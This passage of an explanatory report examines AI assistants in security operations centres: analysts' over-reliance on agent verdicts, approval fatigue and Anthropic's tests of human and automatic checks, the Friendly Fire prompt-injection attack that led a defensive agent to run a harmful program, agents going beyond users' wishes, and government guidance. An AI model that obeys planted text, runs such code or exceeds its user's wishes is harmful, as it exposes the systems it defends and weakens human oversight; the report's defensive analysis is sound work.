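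The agent had judged all the emails in the study correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. Every queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation, and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

| The agent's mistake | Analysts fooled, without the agent | Analysts fooled, with its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email called harmless | 17% | 46% |
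| Harmless email called malicious | 48% | 54% |

The difference in the first row is almost certainly not due to chance, but the difference in the second could easily be. The analysts investigated the agent's alarms for themselves but were less careful when its verdict was "not malicious". This was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that 95% of those verdicts were correct. An attacker who can plant text will try to make the agent give that verdict.

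Bono concludes that having analysts review emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, since they tend to agree with the agent. Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. But 54% of the analysts who saw the false reassurance still caught the malicious email, whereas automatic closing would catch none.

Suppose one analyst reviews 100 emails that the agent has cleared, five of which are malicious. The trial's figures suggest that the review would take 84 minutes, at about 50 seconds per email, and that the analyst would find two or three of the malicious emails and wrongly flag about 13 harmless ones. Such a review might be worthwhile for a bank but not for a small shop.

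#### What analysts do in real work

Banstola and colleagues studied how much analysts relied on an assistant in practice. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's SOC for 14 months, and other experienced analysts used the assistant on real alerts for the last four months. The team compared the assistant's draft with the analyst's final report in 108 cases and found that the analysts had changed the verdict in 36.

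The analysts made 34 of the assistant's verdicts less serious and only two more serious, and the counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Most alerts are harmless, so those 38 may all have been correct. But nobody checked them independently, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed a hidden attack. The pattern is at least consistent with Bono's trial.

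The same study suggests that screenshots of the original sources make an assistant's findings easier to check. Analysts used the assistant on three cases in the four weeks when it reported its findings only as text, and on 105 more in about nine weeks after the researchers added screenshots. Software captured the screenshots, so the model could not have invented them. However, the assistant's text in one report included a suspicious web domain that appeared in none of its sources, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

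Confident wording makes errors harder to catch, and an attacker can make a cover story sound as confident as they like. Participants in the security experiments of *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) sometimes abandoned a correct first answer because the model was confidently wrong, and sometimes ignored correct advice that sounded hesitant.

Adding explanations to the assistant's answers does not reliably reduce over-reliance. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance. In a SOC, this would take up most of the time the assistant was meant to save, so it suits a few serious decisions better than a queue of thousands.

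### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic reported that they accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The figure is a popular argument against human approval, but by itself it doesn't show that anyone was careless. An approval rate combines two quite different rates:

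approval rate = (1 − *d*) × *a*(safe) + *d* × *a*(dangerous)

Here *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, and each *a* is the share of that kind of request that users approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects all ten, along with 60 harmless but unwanted ones. A careless reviewer approves all ten and rejects 70 harmless ones. Both approve 930 requests, or 93%.

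A good reviewer should approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them are safe. By August 2026 the approval rate had risen to 97%, and Anthropic acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. It also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do exercise judgement on larger questions.

Detecting carelessness requires measuring *a*(dangerous) directly. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to have analysts approve actions throughout a shift.

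The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than employees protecting their company. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts with its automatic check, "auto mode". But 13.6% is so far from what careful review would produce that neither point is likely to explain the whole gap.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. People caught only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, or 89.6%. The check did worse in Anthropic's earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the check usually detected the danger but treated approval of something else as approval of this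 action.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the material the agent has read. Planted text therefore can't influence the check directly, but the check also can't trace where a detail in a tool call came from. If an analyst asks an agent to block today's hostile addresses, the check may be unable to detect that one of them came from a false report.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This need not contradict its experiment, because examining two important changes a day is very different from responding to a fiftieth prompt in one session. An organisation can test its own reviewers by occasionally sending them a harmless imitation of a dangerous request.

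### The dispute over defensive agents

The AI Now Institute argues that an agent brought in to defend a system gives attackers a new way to reach it. Its evidence is the Friendly Fire attack, in which the request for a security check led the agent to run the harmful program. The institute believes that developers can't stop current language models from confusing untrusted data with instructions. It calls on governments and others to reconsider using such agents in national security and critical infrastructure.

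The institute recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code, has access to security-critical systems, or produces output that people use for security decisions. This would rule out even a read-only assistant that sorts alerts. The institute does not accept human approval as a solution either, because of automation bias and "prompt fatigue".

The United States government has chosen to use AI more widely in cyber defence. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), that gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to issue directives and guidance on cyber defence. These were to establish or expand federal programmes that enhance "AI-enabled defensive tools", and to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local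 utilities, obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector.

#### The case for wider use

Supporters of giving the assistant more authority point out that attacks are getting faster. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation, and that heavy reliance on manual work was straining defenders. If a team leaves an alert until the next working day, an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face could be over before anyone responds. Hugging Face relied on language models to detect and reconstruct that break-in.

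The measured benefits are substantial. In Bono's trial, analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious. When the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, 80% of its alarms were correct, and 20% of the queue was malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many as the control group. The three heaviest users of Banstola and colleagues' assistant saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per case, though this relies on their own estimates of how long the work took before.

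Speed did not clearly improve protection with the imperfect agent. The combined system found 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss of protection.

Developers also argue that agents have become harder to hijack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 planted-text scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's equivalent mode was 5.83%. Sonnet 5 was among the models that resisted every attempt, but Friendly Fire worked against it in auto mode the same month. The commissioned test used different attacks, which had been optimised against an older model.

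#### How far each side's evidence reaches

AI Now's experiment is strong evidence against letting an agent run unfamiliar code on an important machine. It is much weaker evidence against a read-only assistant, which could mislead an analyst but not run the code. In ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, agrees with AI Now that the flaw is structural. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI says in the same article that the flaw should not rule out AI for defensive work.

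The evidence that assistants speed up work is strongest for sorting and reading, which require little authority. The university's assistant saved time even though it couldn't change anything. But Bono's gain depends on authority, because about 83% of it came from people not reviewing the emails the agent had cleared. A company that had people review those emails would lose most of the benefit.

A rural hospital may have nobody to read its alerts at night, so without an assistant they may go unreviewed. That supports the order's aim of giving such organisations better tools. It also means nobody would be there to notice a hijacked agent, so the hospital is a poor place for one that can change critical systems on its own. The order does not specify how much authority an assistant should have, and a read-only assistant would fit its wording.

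### When acting alone pays

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Letting an assistant act alone pays if the losses avoided by speed exceed the losses from hijackings:

incidents per year × loss avoided per incident > hijacks per year × loss per hijack

Suppose a company has ten incidents a year in which acting immediately, rather than waiting for approval, would save $20,000 each. Letting the assistant act without approval would then save $200,000 a year. If each hijacking of the assistant would cost $2 million, the company would break even at 0.1 hijackings a year, or one every ten years. If it expects them more often than that, it should require approval.

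This version assumes that a reviewer would stop every hijack. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of them, the rest succeed whether or not the company requires approval, and the break-even rate becomes 0.1 ÷ *c* hijacks a year. If the reviewer catches half, letting the assistant act alone is cheaper unless hijacks happen more than once every five years. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even rate is about one hijack every 16 months.

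Human approval is less useful when the reviewer is poor, but that doesn't make it any safer to let the assistant act alone. The next table shows the expected yearly losses if attackers hijack the assistant once in five years.

| Arrangement | Loss from delay | Loss from hijacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Approval by a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $200,000 | $345,600 | $545,600 |
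| Approval by a reviewer who catches 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Approval by a reviewer who catches 90% | $200,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Acts alone behind an automatic check that stops 89% | $0 | $44,000 | $44,000 |

The case for automatic checks in the last row depends on the 89% rate, which Anthropic measured on planted commands that nobody had designed to get past the check. The rate might be far lower against an attacker who had practised on a copy. If the check stopped only 30% of hijacks, the yearly loss would be $280,000, more than with the good reviewer.

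No organisation can yet estimate the hijack rate confidently, because there are no reliable public figures for how often attackers hijack security assistants. The rate may also rise once attackers know that a company's assistant acts alone. The company has more influence over the loss per hijack. If tighter permissions cut that loss from $2 million to $200,000, the break-even rate rises from one hijack in ten years to one a year. The company should also do the calculation separately for each action, since isolating one laptop and redirecting the company's domain have very different costs.

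### What governments advise

Current government guidance is more cautious than the American order. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It puts resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. A month later, the order instructed one of the six agencies that issued this guidance to promote AI-enabled defence.

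It recommends that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. It also recommends that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and that organisations begin with little autonomy, extend it gradually and withdraw it after failures. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) similarly ties an assistant's autonomy to the complexity of the incident and to analysts' trust. An assistant's performance on ordinary alerts is a poor basis for that trust, though, so organisations should test it with hostile text before each increase in its autonomy.

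The Australian agency's separate advice on AI for cyber defence, also from May, is more specific. The agency would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and require human approval for any action that has a high impact or changes the state of a system. Within those limits, it accepts that AI may run several prepared responses at machine speed during a large attack.

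After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and repeated its advice to give them minimum permissions, require approval and deploy them gradually. In August, on a page about another incident, it also told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar middle position. The summary of its *One does not simply defend agentically* says defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much with it.

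A strict reading of "non-sensitive" would exclude most security assistants, because logs contain user names, internal addresses and signs of unfixed weaknesses. Yet the Australian advice on cyber defence includes an example in which a SOC gradually comes to rely on AI to suppress false alarms. The guidance also leaves open whether closing an alert counts as changing the state of a system. If it does, a person should approve it, so agents that close alerts on their own would break the rule. If it doesn't, the rule doesn't cover the action that lets an attacker hide a break-in most quietly.
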